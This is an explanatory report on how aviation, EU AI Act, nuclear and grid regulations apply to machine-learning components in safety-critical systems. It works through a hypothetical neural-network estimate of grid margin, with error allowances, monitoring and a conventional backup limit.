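The concept paper is not binding, though EASA can refer to it in a certification project's formal documents. EASA began turning it into rules in November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will put the framework into use.

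The comment period on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet published its responses by its AI conference that September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A manufacturer therefore still has to satisfy the ordinary certification rules, and the AI guidance indicates what EASA is likely to ask.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit knowledge. It also covers level 3 systems, where the human user may be remote or absent.

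Early approvals may involve a margin display. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois reports that the first application might be a system that warns crews when they risk running off the end of the runway. Such a system compares the distance the aircraft needs to stop with the remaining runway.

EASA sets objectives, and industry is writing a standard on how to meet them. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on AI since 2019. Its draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, covers the development of aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments in August 2025. A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave the end of 2026. A standard like this becomes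 useful for approval once regulators accept it as a way of meeting their rules.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles and planned work. It is less detailed than EASA's numbered objectives, which a developer can go through one by one. The FAA wants to introduce AI gradually, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm, and to rely on existing aviation rules and industry standards where it can.

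It also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. This matters for a displayed limit because engineers can test a fixed model and install the same version on every aircraft. If the model keeps learning, two aircraft in identical conditions could eventually show different limits, and the version in the cockpit would no longer be the one the engineers tested.

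The FAA, too, warns against treating AI as if it were a person, and keeps responsibility with the people who design and use it. It belongs to the group that helped EASA develop its proposal, according to Halldale. In the United States, sections 25.1302 and 25.1309 already apply to an airliner display that uses machine learning. The developer still has to show that crews can use the display and that dangerous errors are rare enough, but has fewer agreed methods for doing so.

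### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law. Articles 13 and 14 apply to the systems that it classes as high-risk.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a grid company, to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider's instructions must describe the system's purpose, tested accuracy, known limitations, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. They must also cover maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect the system's logs.

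Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its abilities and limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and to stop the system safely. The system's design must help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Neither article prescribes a particular display. A provider could show uncertainty as an interval, a cautious bound or a warning flag, as long as the people in charge can oversee the system effectively. An override button alone would not be enough if operators could not tell when to use it.

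Articles 13 and 14 apply differently across sectors. They can apply directly to electricity supply, because the Act lists safety components there as a high-risk use. Aviation and rail have their own safety legislation, and the Act mostly affects products under that legislation indirectly. Article 108 changes the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI safety components take the Act's requirements into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. The Act makes a similar change to the directive on rail interoperability, so the two articles would not apply directly to a learned component in a train's braking computer either.

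The EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For the uses on the Act's own list, including electricity, the date has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it has moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

### Nuclear plants and North American grids

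Nuclear regulators have mainly issued advice on AI. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. They recommend designing the rest of the system so that the plant stays safe if the AI fails. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) has a scale of autonomy on which a display of margins computed by machine learning would rank low, since people would still make the decisions. Neither document replaces the binding conditions in a plant's licence, which require the reactor to stay within its safety limits however the operators calculate their margin.

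The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding standards for grid operators. One of them, TOP-010, addresses the kinds of failures that occurred in the August 2003 blackout. Companies that operate transmission lines must have a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments, and must indicate that quality to control room operators. They also need a monitor that alerts operators if the alarm software fails. The standard does not single out AI, but its requirements would apply to a margin computed by machine learning if a company used it in its real-time assessments, just as they would to a conventional calculation.

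### A hypothetical case: a learned grid margin

Suppose a European grid company wants its control room operators to see how much more demand a region could carry if the worst single failure occurred. Simulating the possible failures takes 10 minutes, but a neural network trained on 40,000 simulated cases estimates this in a second. Operators would use the estimate to decide when to start more generators or ask large customers to reduce their demand.

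The company's lawyers first have to decide whether the network is a safety component under the AI Act. A component counts as one if it has a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. The Act's introduction gives water pressure monitors as an example. The case for including the network is strong if operators rely on the margin it computes to prevent a blackout, and weaker if engineers use the margin only to plan next month's maintenance.

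EASA's guidance does not apply to grids, but the company could use it as a checklist. Combined with Articles 13 and 14, it might lead to the following requirements:

| | What the supplier documents | What operators see | What the company monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The combinations of demand, generation and line failures in the training data | A flag outside those conditions, and which limit to use instead | Every new set of measurements |
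| Error | How far the network overestimates the limit in each type of condition | A margin that already allows for this error | Later results from the full simulation |
| Reasons | How the software identifies the failure that sets the margin | The name of that failure, with more detail on request | Whether the simulation finds the same failure |
| Age | How old the measurements may be | The time of the last valid estimate | Missing or outdated measurements |

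The third row partly addresses the problem of valid explanations, and it gives operators a reason they can act on. The full simulation can show whether losing a particular line really is the worst failure, whereas a list of influential inputs is hard to check.

When a network imitates a simulation, its estimates can contain the simulation's errors as well as its own. EASA calls such a network a surrogate model and wants developers to account for both kinds of error. Suppose the network overestimates the simulated limit by no more than 90 MW in 95 per cent of cases, and engineers allow another 60 MW for errors in the simulation. If the network estimates a limit of 1,500 MW, the display should use 1,500 − 90 − 60 = 1,350 MW. At a demand of 1,200 MW, the margin is 150 MW. Allowing only for the network's error would give a margin of 210 MW.

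Surrogate models are also less accurate near abrupt changes. When a generator can supply no more reactive power, the limit may drop suddenly, and the model may smooth out the drop. The supplier should report accuracy near such points separately, because a good average could hide large errors there.

Once the neural network is in use, running a simulation every 10 minutes allows 144 comparisons a day between the two. If 5 per cent of the network's errors exceed the 90 MW allowance, the company should expect about seven a day. Twenty would be a reason to investigate, though they could all come from a single unusual afternoon. These comparisons can't reveal errors in the simulation itself, so engineers also need to compare the simulation with measurements from real disturbances.

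### What a conventional backup would change

Suppose the company also has a conventional limit of 1,300 MW from a study of the coming season. It could display whichever limit is lower. Operators would then see a margin of 100 MW, and if the learned limit fell to 1,250 MW, the margin would fall to 50 MW. If the network wrongly estimated 1,800 MW, the displayed limit would stay at 1,300 MW.

With this rule, the network can only make operation more cautious. If the network fails, operators lose an early warning but keep the conventional limit. This arrangement resembles the hydrogen system, which has a separate emergency shutdown. Flehmig and colleagues place that system's forecast at usage level D in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. Level D is for AI that is separate from the safety function and cannot affect it. Level A1, at the other end of the scale, is for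 AI that makes automated decisions within a safety system.

The company may not like this rule, because the network then never allows more demand than the old limit did. If operators used the learned limit alone, they could supply another 50 MW. But they would then depend on the network to avoid a collapse, and the company would need much stronger evidence that the learned limit was right, which would make the same network much harder to approve.

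A backup limit is also less independent if it relies on the same information as the neural network's limit. Suppose the seasonal study gives a limit of 1,300 MW with every line in service and 900 MW with one line out. If the control room's software still treats a disconnected line as working, as happened in Ohio, it will select the 1,300 MW limit and may also give the neural network the wrong input. The company therefore needs a second way to confirm which lines are connected.

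Checking the network's answers could reduce the evidence needed for the network itself. EASA suggests that tools used by aviation organisations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies every output. If the grid company used the simulation to confirm each estimate, operators would have to wait 10 minutes before acting on it. The network is most useful when a line has just failed and they cannot wait that long.
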